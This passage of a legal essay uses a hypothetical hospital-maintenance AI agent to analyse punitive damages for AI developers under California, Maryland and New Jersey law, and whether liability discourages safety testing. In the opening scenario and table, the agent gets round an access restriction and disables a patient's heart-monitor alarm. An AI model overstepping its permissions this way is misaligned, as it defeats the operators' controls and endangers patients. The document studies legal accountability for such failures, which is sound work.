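Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each sell an AI agent that maintains hospital computers. In each case, an access restriction blocks the agent during routine work. The agent gets round it and switches off the alarm on a patient's heart monitor, and the patient suffers brain damage. Both chief executives have said publicly that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, a figure many independent experts think is far too high. The companies differ in what they knew about this failure and what they did about it.

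| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent evaded restrictions in tests | 50 times in 100,000 runs | 40 times in 200 runs |
| Company safety policy | Followed | Forbade release above a 1 percent failure rate |
| Internal advice | Release with monitoring | Safety chief warned that the agent would "sooner or later" hurt a patient, and asked for a six-week delay |
| Decision | Added monitoring and outside review | Chief executive read the warning and released the agent to beat a rival |
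| What hospitals were told | The test results, and to keep the agent away from patient monitors | That the agent respects access restrictions |

The patient could probably win compensation from Birch, and perhaps from Alder. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury find negligence without further proof when a model clearly malfunctions. He reasons that the developer must either have missed a precaution that would have revealed the danger or have released the model knowing about it. Only a developer that knew of the danger should face punitive damages, so the malfunction alone cannot justify them.

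Alder asks for summary judgment on punitive damages. It clearly knew of the failure, because its published report describes it. The report also estimates that one evasion in 1,000 will injure someone. With one evasion per 2,000 tasks, the chance of injury is one in 2 million per task. The patient's lawyers reply that Alder expected its agents to perform 10 million tasks a year, and therefore expected five injuries a year. With an average of five, the chance of at least one injury in a year is more than 99 percent.

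In California, Alder should still win. The patient can argue that Alder was aware of probable dangerous consequences, because injury to someone was almost certain. But she must also prove despicable conduct, which is difficult because Alder monitored the agent and told hospitals not to connect it to patient monitors. Her case would be strongest if she could show that Alder did nothing after learning that hospitals were ignoring the instruction. Alder faces more risk if the judge lets the claim go to trial, since jurors in Viscusi's experiments punished companies that had written down a risk calculation. If the jury awarded punitive damages, an appeal court would have to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found malice highly probable, and should strike the award.

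Birch offers testimony from three respected scientists who put the chance of extinction below 0.1 percent. The judge should exclude it, along with the chief executive's estimate of 10 percent, because neither concerns hospital alarms. Birch has a better argument if its engineers thought the test was unrealistic, perhaps because hospitals seldom block an agent in the middle of a task. That would be a real disagreement about the danger that injured the patient. A message from the chief executive accepting the engineers' argument before the release would help Birch a great deal. If its lawyers came up with the argument after the accident, it would show very little about what he had believed.

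Either way, a California judge should let a jury decide. The safety chief described the danger, and the chief executive read the description and chose the earlier date over a six-week delay. The false assurance to hospitals makes Birch's conduct worse because it discouraged them from protecting their patients. If the jury found for the patient, Birch could not win on appeal by relying on its engineers, because the court would have to assume that the jury disbelieved them, as the court in *Johnson* assumed that the jury disbelieved Monsanto's claims of sincerity.

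Under Maryland's actual-knowledge rule, Alder could argue that it honestly believed its monitoring and instructions would keep patients safe, the kind of belief that protected Pittsburgh Corning. Birch would probably lose because its safety chief's warning mentioned patients. If the safety chief had written only that the agent might delete a hospital's billing records, Birch could argue that it knew of a danger to its customers but not to patients, and Maryland's courts might well accept that argument.

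New Jersey's statute gives Birch its best chance, because it requires knowledge of a high degree of probability of harm to another. Birch would argue that few evasions involve medical equipment, so no individual patient faced a high probability of injury. The patient would answer that "sooner or later" means someone was almost certain to be hurt. The outcome depends on whether the court adds up the risk across everyone in the hospitals. If it does, Alder also knew of a high probability of harm, and would have to rely on its precautions to show that it did not wantonly disregard the danger.

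In each of these states, the result does not depend on who is right about extinction. Birch could still face punitive damages if every expert put the chance at zero.

### Whether liability punishes candour

Alder behaved much better than Birch, but its published report would be the patient's most useful exhibit. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect in tort law. Testing a product may create evidence that it causes harm and that the company knew, and evidence of knowledge exposes the company to punitive damages. A company can avoid creating either kind of evidence by not testing. The problem is especially bad for AI, he argues, because society needs people to keep looking for the dangers, and most of those who could discover them work for the developers.

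The usual reply is that punitive damages punish disregard, and a company that finds a danger and deals with it has not disregarded it. Alder should win in all three states on this ground. But it would first have to go through a lawsuit in which the jury sees its own calculation of five injuries a year, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise the next company not to make such a calculation.

Developers may also face punitive damages if they avoid learning about a risk. *West* allowed punishment for a conscious decision not to investigate, and Maryland law treats someone who thinks a fact is probably true and avoids confirming it as knowing it. AI developers are unusually exposed to both rules because of their public statements. An executive who has warned that AI might kill everyone would struggle to explain why he saw no reason to test whether his company's agent obeys hospital access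 restrictions.

California's SB 53 limits a developer's freedom to stay silent only about catastrophic risks, so it would not have applied to a failure like Birch's, which injured one patient. Compulsory insurance might help with smaller risks. Under Weil's plan, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover its system before deploying it, and the insurer would presumably charge more, or refuse, if the developer had no test results to show.

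His punitive damages might make the candour problem worse. In the clinical trial example, raising the estimated chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would add $1 billion to the award. A developer that expected its published estimate to appear in court would have a strong reason to publish a low one or none. Trout's survey avoids some of this, because the government could exclude a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee.

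Ramakrishnan argues that switching to strict liability would not solve the problem either. Evidence that a company knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that its product causes harm would become even more costly to it. He suggests several laws that would instead penalise companies for staying ignorant. A developer that injured someone would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent experts to look for dangers of that kind. If it caused a catastrophe without having employed such experts, its officers and directors could be personally liable.

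These laws would help Alder, which had paid for outside review, and remove much of the advantage a company gets from never looking for risks. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough, because any liability gives a company some reason not to find out what its product has done. He would also require developers to investigate the risks before anyone is hurt, and give government officials or independent experts the power to check their work.
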